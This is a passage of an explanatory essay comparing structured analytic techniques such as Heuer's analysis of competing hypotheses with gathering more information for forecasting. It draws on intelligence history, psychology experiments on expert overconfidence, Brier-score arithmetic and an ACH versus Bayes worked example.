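# Do structured analytic aids improve forecasts more than additional information?

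## What did Heuer argue, and how can structure and information be compared?

A structured analytic aid is any explicit procedure that organises how a person or group turns evidence into a judgement. Examples include a list of assumptions to check before signing a report, a table that sets every piece of evidence against every possible explanation, and a fixed routine for collecting experts' estimates and averaging them. Forecasters who want to be right more often can adopt such an aid or learn more about whatever they are forecasting. Both take time and money, and it is not obvious which improves accuracy more.

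Richards J. Heuer Jr., an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), made the best-known case for structured analytic aids in a 1979 article and again in his 1999 book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He argued that experienced analysts usually gain less from more facts than from help in organising what they already know. In his field, new facts were expensive because someone had to recruit an agent or launch a satellite to get them. People who judge whether an AI model has reached a capability threshold (a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires new safeguards) now face the same choice between gathering more evidence and organising what they have, but they can often get more evidence just by running the model again.

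Two kinds of aid recur in the research. Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step methods that agencies teach intelligence analysts. The most famous is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which uses a matrix to find the explanation with the least evidence against it. Structured elicitation uses a fixed protocol to collect, discuss and combine experts' numerical estimates.

### Much collection, little analysis

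In late 1970 the Nixon administration asked James Schlesinger, an assistant director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to survey the country's intelligence agencies. In OMB's *A Review of the Intelligence Community* (1971), he complained that costs had almost doubled in a decade while the quality of the product had not kept pace. Satellite photographs had greatly improved what Washington knew about the military strength of possible enemies, but the growth in other kinds of collection had brought no similar gain in understanding what foreign governments intended or how their politics worked.

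Schlesinger put much of the blame on incentives. Every agency saw its collection programmes as the way to survive and grow, so officials responded to criticism of a bad estimate by asking for more collection, and they seldom asked whether a further small reduction in uncertainty was worth the money. Analysis remained "the stepchild of the community", and analysts had weak career prospects and more data than they could handle. Hypotheses hardened into dogma, and the agencies tended to overlook unpleasant possibilities, among which Schlesinger listed a Soviet willingness to invade Czechoslovakia. He proposed an administrative remedy, a fundamental reform of the bodies that ran the agencies and set their budgets.

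Heuer reached a similar complaint by a different route. He spent 24 years in CIA operations, mostly abroad, before he worked on analysis. According to the CIA's September 2018 memorial, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, one case turned him towards questions of method. Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet KGB officer, had defected to the United States, and for about a decade from the mid-1960s CIA officers fought over whether he was genuine or a plant. Heuer read the thousand-page case against Nosenko and found it persuasive, but changed his mind after later reading the case in his favour. He decided that both documents were lawyers' briefs, whose writers had selected evidence to suit their conclusions. More files would probably not have ended the dispute, since each side could have gone on selecting from them.

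In 1975 Heuer moved to the analytic side of the CIA, where he joined a group that developed methods for political analysis and forecasting, and soon led it. He published "Do You Really Need More Information?" in the spring 1979 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the agency's journal, and retired the same year. The article became chapter 5 of the book. Heuer relied on other people's experiments. He explained in the preface that he had picked the findings of cognitive psychology that seemed most relevant to intelligence analysts and put them into language they could use, and that he expected some psychologists to complain of oversimplification. His argument therefore rests on research from the 1960s and 1970s, selected by a practitioner who was arguing for a position.

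### The argument, step by step

Heuer's article used two findings to challenge a common, unstated assumption in intelligence work that analysts go wrong mainly because they lack information.

Heuer argued that once an experienced analyst has the minimum information needed for an informed judgement, more information generally does not improve accuracy but does increase confidence, to the point of overconfidence. In experiments with horse-race handicappers, clinical psychologists and other experts, extra information made the experts surer of their judgements without making the judgements noticeably better. People who cite Heuer tend to omit his condition that the analyst is experienced and already has the minimum information.

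The other finding is that analysts are bad at describing their own mental models, the mostly implicit beliefs they hold about which variables matter and how they are related. Heuer's main illustration is a study in which stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities from figures such as dividend yield and the price-to-earnings ratio. Afterwards they explained how much weight they had given each figure, in enough detail for someone else to follow the same rules. The researchers could then compare these explanations with a statistical model fitted to the predictions. Heuer counted at least eight studies of this type in different fields, and in all of them the fitted model described the expert's decisions better than the expert did. The experts overrated the minor factors, and a few major variables largely determined their decisions.

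If that is right, an analyst's request for more information is weak evidence that more information would help, because the analyst does not know which of the facts they already have are affecting their answer.

Heuer then asked what sort of information a newcomer to the pile might be, and he distinguished four types:

1. More detail about variables that are already in the analysis. Much raw intelligence reporting falls here.
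2. Additional variables that the analyst had not considered. The handicappers in the racing experiment received this sort of information.
3. Corrected values for variables already in the analysis. A handicapper learns that a horse will carry 106 pounds when he had expected 110, or an analyst learns that a dissident group is stronger than anyone had thought.
4. Knowledge of which variables matter most and how they relate to one another: whether the weight a horse carries, for instance, counts for more than other things that affect its running. This is information about the mental model itself.

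Heuer argued that a judgement normally becomes more accurate only when analysts correct the values of its variables or improve their mental model. He thought extra detail and extra variables, which make up most of the material analysts work with, barely affect accuracy but raise confidence because the conclusion appears to rest on so much data.

Heuer's scheme for classifying new information is hard to apply. He conceded that a single report about a factor nobody had considered, such as an authoritative report of a planned coup, can have a major impact on an analyst's judgement. Such a report seems to add a variable, but Heuer classed it under corrected values or knowledge of what matters. The classification then depends partly on the report's effect, which makes the claim that additional variables seldom help nearly true by definition. An analyst deciding whether to pay for a new source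 has to classify the information before seeing its effect. Heuer's wording also blurs the difference between influence on a judgement and influence on the outcome. He wrote of variables that have no significant influence "on our judgment", but a variable may matter a great deal to the outcome and make no difference to a forecast because the forecaster never used it. Somebody who used it properly would gain from having it.

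### Data-driven and conceptually driven analysis

Heuer argued that how much new data helps depends on the question. His example of data-driven analysis is assessing the combat readiness of a military division. Fairly well-established rules cover what information is important and how to analyse it, and analysts who are taught these rules will reach the same or similar results. If the model is correct and the analyst applies it properly, accuracy depends entirely on how accurate and complete the data are, so Heuer considered collecting more data worthwhile for questions of this kind.

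Conceptually driven analysis is at the opposite end of the range. The question has no clear boundaries, and there are many relevant variables but little tested theory about how they combine. Two analysts can read the same reports and disagree, or agree for different reasons. The answer depends at least as much on the conceptual framework as on the data. Heuer put the political analyst on a current-intelligence desk in this category, even though cables and news reports determine what that analyst works on each day. He reasoned that someone who must interpret an unexpected event within hours may have only one incomplete report. Almost everything else in the interpretation comes from the analyst's picture of how events normally run in that country.

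The pattern Schlesinger described in 1971 fits this division well. Photographs improved estimates of military capability, where analysts broadly knew how to use them. Other newly collected information improved estimates of intentions much less.

Heuer thought experience seldom corrects bad mental models, for two reasons. First, people readily absorb information that agrees with what they believe, and they overlook contrary information or explain it away. Much of this happens before any conscious thought. Second, analysts get little systematic feedback. Even when an event they predicted happens, they usually cannot tell whether it happened for the reasons they gave.

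Heuer therefore rejected the common view of intelligence work as a mosaic or jigsaw, in which analysts collect small pieces until an image appears. In practice, he wrote, analysts find pieces that would fit many different pictures, so they form a picture first and then choose pieces for it. The mosaic view also gives analysts a constant reason to collect everything, because nobody can know in advance which piece will fit. Heuer preferred to compare analysis to medical diagnosis. A doctor notes the symptoms, uses knowledge of the body to think of illnesses that could explain them, and orders tests to tell those illnesses apart. Analysts who work this way still collect information, but their hypotheses guide what they look for.

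The medical comparison introduces another idea from the same book, diagnosticity, which is how much a piece of evidence helps to decide between hypotheses. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause one. Heuer's intelligence example is the list of warning signs for a military attack. Many of the signs fit an attack and a bluff intended to apply diplomatic pressure equally well, so an analyst could observe twenty of them and be no closer to knowing which is under way.

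### What he did not claim

Heuer warned in the article that the experimental findings "should not necessarily be accepted at face value" and that additional information does make analysis more accurate in some circumstances. He also noted that more information does not always raise an analyst's confidence, because contradictory information can lower it. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that analysts need either more truly useful information, by which he mostly meant reliable reports from well-placed human sources, or a more accurate mental model and better tools for making sense of what they have. He did not claim, as readers sometimes suggest, that information is useless to experts or that a good method can replace it.

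Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, wrote the foreword to Heuer's book and concluded from it that information and expertise are necessary but not sufficient. He admitted that, after more than thirty years in the business, he was biased towards thinking there is no such thing as too much of either. He was troubled that analysts too often interpret new information through their existing model instead of using it to re-examine the model's premises.

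Heuer saw inherent limits on what better collection could still achieve and much room for work on analysis, so he suggested that the agencies might profitably divert resources from some of the more costly collection programmes. This was the least supported part of his case. The experiments he cited show experts failing to benefit from extra information, but the claim that an aid would help them needs separate evidence. The closest he offered was research on medical diagnosis, in which students who stressed thorough collection over forming and testing hypotheses were less accurate than average. That research compared people with different habits; nobody had taught the habit and then measured a gain.

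### Measuring a forecast

An analytic aid and a new piece of information can be compared by how much each improves forecast accuracy, which is usually measured with the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

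Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. That person's average Brier score is 0.21, and a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones will do better.

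One more quantity is needed, the warranted probability: the probability that the available evidence supports when somebody reads it correctly. Call it p, and call the forecast q. The event happens with probability p, in which case the forecaster scores (1−q)², and fails to happen with probability 1−p, for a score of q². The average is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

and, after adding and subtracting p²,

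expected Brier score = p(1−p) + (q−p)²

The first part, p(1−p), is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster read the evidence perfectly. New information reduces it on average, but structure cannot. The second part, (q−p)², is the error from misjudging the evidence, and it grows with the gap between the forecaster's stated probability, q, and the probability the evidence supports, p. Structure can narrow that gap without new information.

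Suppose the evidence supports a 60% probability. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.24. Another reads the same file, becomes too sure, and says 90%. The 30-point overstatement adds 0.3² = 0.09, raising the expected score to 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 of someone who knows nothing and answers 50%.

Heuer's distinctions translate fairly well into these terms. In data-driven analysis, an agreed procedure keeps q close to p, so most of the remaining error is uncertainty, which better data will reduce. In conceptually driven analysis, the misjudgement may be large. Knowledge of which variables matter can reduce either part of the error. Research that establishes a new relationship reduces uncertainty, while a procedure that gets analysts to apply a relationship their evidence already supported reduces misjudgement. The formula is hard to apply because nobody observes p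 for a single political question, and in conceptually driven analysis experts disagree about what p is. Researchers can only compare average scores over many forecasts and infer from the design of the experiment which part of the error has changed.

### A break-even case

Take a question on which the evidence supports 30% and the forecaster says 60%. The expected score is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30.

An aid that halves the misjudgement brings the forecast down to 45%. The penalty for misjudgement falls to 0.15² = 0.0225, and the expected score falls to about 0.233. Because the formula squares the misjudgement, halving it removes three quarters of the penalty.

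The forecaster could instead keep the same habits and receive a new test. The test is positive in 80% of the cases where the event is going to happen (its sensitivity) and in 20% of the cases where it is not (its false-positive rate). The chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The warranted probability is 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, after a positive result and 0.06/0.62, or just under 10%, after a negative one. A positive result leaves slightly more uncertainty than before, 0.233 against 0.21, because 63% is closer to an even chance than 30% is. A negative result leaves much less, 0.087. The average uncertainty over both results is about 0.143. If the forecaster still reads everything 0.3 too high, the misjudgement still adds 0.09, and the expected score is again about 0.233.

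| Situation | Remaining uncertainty | Cost of misjudgement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: evidence supports 30%, forecast 60% | 0.2100 | 0.0900 | 0.3000 |
| Aid halves the misjudgement | 0.2100 | 0.0225 | 0.2325 |
| New test, same misjudgement | 0.1426 | 0.0900 | 0.2326 |
| Aid and new test together | 0.1426 | 0.0225 | 0.1651 |
| New test, forecaster stays at 60% regardless | 0.1426 | 0.1574 | 0.3000 |
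| Test that repeats known evidence | 0.2100 | 0.0900 | 0.3000 |

With these numbers, the aid and the test save the same amount, and using both saves the sum of the two. This tie depends on how badly the forecaster initially misread the evidence. Someone who is only 0.1 too high starts at 0.22; the same aid then saves less than 0.01, while the same test still saves 0.067, about nine times as much. If the forecaster is more than 0.3 off, the aid saves more than the test. Even a perfect aid cannot get below 0.21 without the test, and even a perfect test cannot get below 0.09 if the forecaster still misreads the evidence by 0.3.

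The arithmetic leaves out cost, which was half of Schlesinger's complaint and half of Heuer's. It also assumes that the forecaster misreads the new evidence by exactly as much as the old. A test result with a clear meaning might both move the forecast towards the truth and reduce the misjudgement, while an ambiguous result might increase the misjudgement.

In the fifth row of the table, the forecaster receives the new test but ignores it. The evidence now supports a more confident forecast, so the remaining uncertainty falls, but the gap between forecast and evidence grows by the same amount and the score stays at 0.30. An experiment with this result would seem to show that the information was worthless, even though it was good and an aid that made the forecaster use it would produce the full improvement in the score.

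A test that only repeats known evidence adds no information. The warranted probability stays at 30% however well anybody reads the result, so at best the forecast does not move. But the forecaster at 60% may mistake a repeated positive for a new one. A new positive from this test is four times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not, so the forecaster's odds would go from 3:2 to 6:1, or about 86%. The forecaster would be more confident, but the expected score would worsen from 0.30 to about 0.52.

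## Does more information make experts' forecasts more accurate?

Heuer's claim that extra information raises experts' confidence but not their accuracy rests above all on an experiment with horse-race handicappers, people who study horses' records to predict races. The psychologist Paul Slovic described it in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973), a talk he gave that May at a meeting on quantitative research in finance. His main aim was to explain why people depart from policies they want to follow. He included the racing study because he thought handicapping was much like investment analysis, since both require a skilled person to combine many numbers.

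### Eight handicappers

Slovic's team at the Oregon Research Institute chose eight handicappers for their expertise and showed each of them a list of 88 variables from horses' past-performance charts. Each man picked the variables he would want if he could have only 5, then 10, 20 and 40. The researchers gave him those variables for 40 past races, after removing anything that would identify the horses. For each race, he predicted the top five finishers with 5 variables per horse, then again with 10, 20 and 40, and stated his confidence each time.

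*Additional information*, a chapter of online notes on decision-making, gives the group's results. The handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time whether they had five, ten or 40 variables. The races had about ten horses each, so guessing would have been right about 10% of the time. With five variables, the handicappers expected to be right 19% of the time, which was close. They expected 24% with ten variables and more than 30% with 40.

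If every pick carried the average confidence, that overconfidence would worsen the expected Brier score for "my horse will win" from about 0.142 with five variables to at least 0.158 with 40. Someone who named the same horses but gave each a 10% chance would score 0.146, better than the handicappers would with 40 variables.

Slovic was more cautious about the experiment than most people who cite it. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), published on an investors' website, reproduces long extracts from his talk. In them, Slovic said that his team was still conducting the study and called the unchanged average accuracy "somewhat misleading". With more information, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident.

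Even those individual differences may be luck. A handicapper who picks 17% of winners gets about seven races right out of 40, and chance often moves that total by two or three. The experiment was too small to show whether a handicapper benefited slightly or not at all. It could also have missed a real gain of two or three percentage points in the group's average.

Slovic also found that when the handicappers judged a race a second time, they often contradicted themselves, and they did so more when they had more information. This was true whether the researchers counted changes in the predicted winner, changes anywhere in the top five, or the total difference in ranks. Such inconsistency adds random error to a forecast, so the extra variables may have contained something useful that the handicappers lost by combining 40 numbers less consistently than five. A statistical formula would have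 avoided this problem because it treats the same numbers the same way every time.

The design also made a large gain unlikely. Each handicapper had already chosen his five best variables, so the experiment measured what he gained from variables he considered less important. The experiment is a fair model of an analyst who already receives the main reporting on a country and asks for the rest, but not of one who lacks vital information.

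Some of the handicappers' extra confidence may also have come from going over the same race repeatedly. They always went from less information to more, and had already committed to a ranking three times by the time they saw 40 variables. People also settle on an answer early. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports seven studies in which more than 2,000 people reached conclusions on less evidence than they expected to use. The researchers reasoned that people start to take a stance from the first piece of evidence, but forget this when they imagine patiently weighing all of it.

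### A case file in four parts

The other main experiment Heuer cites avoids one of these problems, because the judges did not choose the order of the information. For *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people a case file about a real young man. Eight were clinical psychologists and the rest were psychology students, mostly at graduate level. They read the file in four parts and, after each part, answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would get about 20% right.

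| What the judges had read | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the man | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Also his childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Also his school and college years | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Also his army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

The judges' confidence rose by almost 20 percentage points, while their accuracy rose by less than two. By the end, they thought they had answered about half the questions correctly, but they had got little more than a quarter right.

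The study offers only limited evidence about accuracy, though, because the judges were hardly better than guessing at any stage. Heuer's claim was about experienced analysts who already have the minimum information they need for an informed judgement. Judges who scored 28% after reading the whole file arguably never had that minimum. The file may not have contained the answers, or clinical training in 1965 may not have given anyone a sound way to extract them. Oskamp also used a single case, and another man's case might have been easier to judge.

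Heuer also drew on *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), for which Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched physicians work through simulated cases in which actors played some of the patients. The physicians thought of a few possible diagnoses within minutes and used those to decide what to ask next, rather than collecting all the facts first. Physicians who gathered information more thoroughly were not reliably better at diagnosis. A common mistake was to treat an uninformative finding as support for a diagnosis the physician already favoured.

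This fits Heuer's view that hypotheses should guide collection, but it is weaker evidence that extra information is useless, because the physicians decided how much to ask. A doctor who recognises a disease at once can stop early while a baffled doctor keeps asking, which would hide any benefit from the questions. Elstein's team also found that a physician who did well on one case might do badly on the next, which suggests that success depended heavily on knowing about the particular disease.

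### Football and basketball

Later researchers mostly extended the early experiments instead of repeating them, and moved to sport, where many events have clear outcomes. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, reported three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more relevant information. They suggested that people do not allow for their limited ability to use the information.

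The psychologist Art Markman described one of the three studies in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games from statistics such as average yards gained, without seeing the schools' names. They began with six measures for each team and received six more at a time until they had 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and their confidence from 68% to 79%.

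Markman treated accuracy as unchanged, and the four-point rise may indeed be chance. If it is real, the information's value depends on how someone uses the forecasts. A person who bets on the predicted winner at even odds would win four more bets in every hundred. The Brier score also depends on the stated probability. If every forecast carried the average confidence, the expected score would be about 0.236 with either six or 30 measures, because the growing overconfidence would cancel the improvement in the picks. An aid that held confidence down to 67% would have preserved the benefit of the added information, bringing the score to 0.221.

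Other information can make predictions worse. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the half-time score. Half also saw the teams' names. They predicted less accurately, because they relied less on the statistics and tended to back familiar teams against the odds. Yet the names made basketball fans more confident, and the fans believed that the names improved their predictions. In an experiment with real betting, fans who knew the names earned less money.

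Ignoring the names would not have made a forecaster less accurate, so the harm came entirely from how people used them. Hiding the names would have been a simple and effective aid. *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions* (Ayton, Onkal and McReynolds, 2011) similarly found that Turkish students who knew very little about English football picked teams whose names or cities they recognised and predicted English matches about as well as English students did.

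*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports the largest set of experiments in this area, 19 in all, in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about professional games. People who first predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were then worse at predicting which team would win. Kelly ruled out inattention and fatigue as explanations. These people received no new facts and only followed a procedure that made them think about the game in more detail. Many analytic aids require the same kind of thinking, so the result is also a warning for their designers.

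### Learning what the signs mean

Any extra information in these experiments was more facts about the case at hand. Past cases with known outcomes differ because they can teach a forecaster which facts matter. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) tested how such cases affect confidence, and the results surprised them.

The researchers had expected to show that studying worthless examples makes people overconfident. In the first experiment, participants spent five minutes looking at ten copies of a short Latin sentence, five in American handwriting and five in European. Only some participants saw labels giving the writer's continent. Everyone then classified ten new samples and gave the probability of being right. The researchers had picked samples that an earlier group of students could identify only about half the time. They thought nobody could learn the task, but the participants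 who had seen labels got 77% right.

In another test, the researchers asked participants to classify stomach ulcers as malignant or benign from seven signs that nobody had explained to them. Eight labelled examples raised accuracy to 76%. The labels stopped helping only when the tasks were harder.

| Task (chance level) | Correct, labelled examples | Confidence, labelled examples | Correct, unlabelled examples | Confidence, unlabelled examples |
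|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (50%) | 77.0% | 74.5% | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Ulcers (50%) | 76.3% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Stock prices (50%) | 49.3% | 64.3% | 44.0% | 67.1% |
| Horse races (33%) | 41.5% | 60.3% | 39.1% | 65.1% |
| Children's drawings (50%) | 54.1% | 66.7% | 52.3% | 67.7% |
| Children's drawings, with a warning that the task might be impossible (50%) | 57.7% | 63.1% | 45.6% | 62.7% |

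When the labelled examples taught people something, their confidence and accuracy rose together, and they ended up slightly underconfident. In a later experiment, people who studied just one pair of labelled ulcers reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for people who studied no examples.

This supports Heuer's opinion that knowing which variables matter is worth more than further detail. It also complicates the choice between structure and information, because the labelled ulcers improved people's mental models but were themselves information that somebody had to collect. The ulcer cases were artificial, and their labels followed signs that doctors had already validated, so the participants were learning a tidier pattern than they would find in a hospital. Political analysts rarely have past cases with clear labels. Heuer could have known about these results before he published his article,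 since his name is on the report's distribution list, which was revised in August 1978.

In the harder tasks, useless examples did not increase overconfidence. People who had seen no labels already gave probabilities of about 65%, almost regardless of the task and their ability to do it. When the researchers warned participants that the drawings might be impossible to tell apart, and invited them to answer 50% for every one if they felt totally uncertain, only six of 76 did so. In another experiment, the researchers generated election results at random, so there was nothing to learn, but every group still gave median odds of at least 2 to 1 that its prediction was right. Fischhoff and Slovic concluded that merely being able to think of a rule persuades people that it has some validity. However, their participants had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper and were not experts in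 anything they judged.

### How far the finding about confidence extends

People can be underconfident as well as overconfident. The psychologist Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how striking it looks, from its weight, which depends on things such as sample size. He found that people are overconfident when evidence is strong but has little weight, and underconfident when it is weak but has a lot of weight.

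Suppose, for example, that a coin is biased 60% towards heads or 60% towards tails, with each equally likely at the start. Four heads in five tosses look like convincing evidence of a bias towards heads, and they make that bias about 77% likely. Fifty-two heads in 100 tosses look like almost no evidence, but they make it about 84% likely. Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters here, and it is three after five tosses and four after 100. Someone who judges by the proportion of heads will be too sure after five tosses and not sure enough after 100, so the extra information lowers their confidence when it should raise it.

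The way people express uncertainty may matter too. In a 1986 experiment, participants gave a range for an unknown quantity instead of choosing an answer and stating their confidence in it as a percentage. With more information, their predictions improved, their ranges widened and their overconfidence fell.

These findings don't make a forecaster's own sense of having enough information more trustworthy. beSpacific's *People think they already know everything they need to make decisions* describes an experiment in which Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher found that people strongly tend to believe they have enough information for a decision, however much they actually have. Heuer worried about analysts who always ask for more reports, but an analyst who asks for none may be just as mistaken about what the file contains.

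### Bettors who follow a changing track

Racing also provides some of the better evidence that people can use new information. Johnson, O'Brien and Sung (2010), in *Assessing Bettors' Ability to Process Dynamic Information*, studied the odds on 16,344 runners in 1,671 races at Wolverhampton, an English track, between 1995 and 2000. The organisers assigned each horse a numbered starting stall at random. Sand tended to collect on the inside of the sloping track and slow the horses there, so horses starting from the outer stalls had an advantage.

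The managers tried to remove this advantage by resurfacing the track, altering the drainage and raking the sand differently, sometimes between two races on the same day. They never announced the changes in raking. Most bettors placed their bets in shops far from the track, so they could discover that the advantage had changed only by studying results. Johnson and colleagues found that bettors still arrived at well-calibrated probabilities by using simple rules and feedback from past races.

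Unlike Slovic's handicappers, these bettors were updating the value of a variable they already knew to be important, which is a kind of information Heuer expected to help. They also had money at stake and saw the result of every race. But the odds combine the bets of many people, including some with inside knowledge from owners and trainers, so accurate odds do not mean that the typical bettor was well calibrated. The researchers also did not compare bettors who had more information with those who had less.

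Bettors in Hong Kong used the same sort of information less consistently. Johnson, Liu and Schnytzer, in *To What Extent do Investors in a Financial Market Anchor Their Judgments*, found that bettors relied too much on evidence from earlier race meetings about starting positions under certain conditions. They appeared to use the most recent results appropriately, but also only under some conditions.

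### Dahl's case for collection

Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) is the most direct challenge to Heuer from within intelligence studies. Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, disputed the common view that surprise attacks succeed because analysts fail to make sense of warnings they already have. He compared successful attacks with ones that the authorities prevented. General warnings were often plentiful before both kinds of attack but seldom led anyone to act. Prevention required precise intelligence about the particular attack and leaders willing to listen to it.

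Dahl's clearest comparison is between Pearl Harbor and Midway. In late 1941 American leaders expected war with Japan but had no specific intelligence that the fleet in Hawaii was the target. Six months later, navy codebreakers learned enough about Japan's next operation for Admiral Chester Nimitz to have his carriers waiting near Midway. Nimitz could not have worked out where to send them just by reasoning better about Japanese intentions in general. Dahl found the same pattern in terrorism. In 1993 the FBI stopped a plot to bomb landmarks in New York because it had an informant inside the group.

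Dahl's cases concern prevention, which needs more than an accurate forecast. An official might correctly put the chance of an attack this year at 40% and still not know which building to guard. Dahl's comparison also favours specific intelligence to some extent, because the authorities usually need details of a plot to stop it, so nearly all the successes will include them. The more revealing cases are those in which leaders received precise intelligence and disregarded it. Dahl acknowledges that this happens, since he says prevention also requires receptive leaders.

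Midway also suggests that collection and analysis are hard to separate. The codebreakers knew that the Japanese called their target "AF", but American officers disagreed about which place that was. The codebreakers suspected Midway, so they arranged for the base there to report, in a message the Japanese could read, that its water plant had broken down. The Americans soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. This new fact was decisive because the codebreakers had first worked out which fact would settle the argument.

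Neither Slovic nor Oskamp tested information of that sort. Slovic's handicappers received variables they had already ranked as less useful, and Oskamp's judges kept reading a life story that never raised their accuracy far above chance. These results are good evidence that experts can become much more confident without becoming noticeably more accurate, and the football studies support this. The evidence that experts' accuracy has reached a limit is weak, because the same people might have done better with a more informative fact, some past cases with known outcomes, or a more consistent way of combining the information they had.

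## Do the techniques taught to intelligence analysts improve their judgement?

Heuer proposed giving experts who combine information badly a procedure to follow, and intelligence agencies have since taught their analysts dozens of structured analytic techniques. A RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, follows an official guide in sorting these into three kinds. Diagnostic techniques, such as ACH or a check of key assumptions, lay out the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Contrarian techniques challenge the current view, for example by having two teams argue for rival explanations. Imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming and writing alternative scenarios, widen the range of possibilities.

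Analysts could choose whether to use these techniques until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the agencies' false conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 law then required American agencies to use them, and other Western countries made similar reforms. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommended the techniques for dealing with ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote a companion volume for its foundation courses, also called *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008).

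Manuals teaching these techniques spread before there was much evidence that they worked. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the US government's 2009 manual called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data without citing any research. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found that none of the agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis.

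### ACH on a small example

Suppose a country's tanks gather near a neighbour's border. An analyst using ACH first lists the possible explanations: a routine exercise, a bluff to win concessions, or preparations for an attack. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter that sets out the method, Heuer advised making this list with a group of analysts who have different perspectives. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and nobody can pick the right explanation if it is not on the list.

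The analyst then lists the evidence and draws a matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst works across each row, rating how consistent that piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from +2 (very consistent) to −2 (very inconsistent). The manuals don't define "consistent" precisely, but Heuer suggested asking how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The matrix below shows invented answers to that question, with the ratings in brackets.

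| | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks gather near the border | 90% (+2) | 90% (+2) | 90% (+2) |
| Army hospitals stock up on blood | 30% (−1) | 50% (0) | 90% (+2) |
| The army cancels all leave | 30% (−1) | 50% (0) | 90% (+2) |
| Diplomats' families stay in the neighbour's capital | 90% (+2) | 50% (0) | 30% (−1) |
| **ACH score** | **−2** | **0** | **−1** |
| Bayes' rule, hypotheses equally likely at the start | 18.0% | 27.8% | 54.1% |
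| Bayes' rule, starting from 80%, 15% and 5% | 67.7% | 19.6% | 12.7% |

The first row is equally consistent with every hypothesis, so the analyst deletes it. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings in each column and favours the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero, which here is the bluff. In the remaining steps, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, reports the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, and names future events that would change the assessment.

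Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, gives a different answer. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely and the pieces of evidence are independent under each one, an attack comes first, at 54%. The blood and the cancelled leave are both much more likely before an attack than during a bluff, and together they outweigh the fact that the families stayed. ACH leaves this out because it counts only evidence against a hypothesis.

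Mandel and colleagues suspected that this rule came from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but one piece of conflicting evidence seldom disproves an intelligence hypothesis. For example, a government planning a surprise attack might leave its diplomats' families in place because moving them would give the plan away.

ACH also has no step for base rates, which are how often each explanation is true in similar cases. If 80% of such build-ups are exercises, 15% are bluffs and 5% are attacks, an exercise is the most likely explanation by Bayes' rule, but ACH ranked it last. An analyst could add the base rates as another row of evidence, but 15% and 5% would both rate −2 on the same scale. The exercise and the bluff would then tie on −2, although the exercise is more than three times as likely.

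The two methods differ on the numbers used here but agree on many other sets of evidence. Heuer's rule also guards against the mistake of accumulating signs of an attack when those signs fit a bluff equally well.

### Fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues ran the most direct test of ACH on working analysts. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to two equal groups. One group took its agency's ACH course just before the experiment and had to use the method. The other took the course afterwards and could work however it liked.

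The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Because the evidence came with exact percentages, the researchers could calculate the warranted probability for each tribe, which they put at 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

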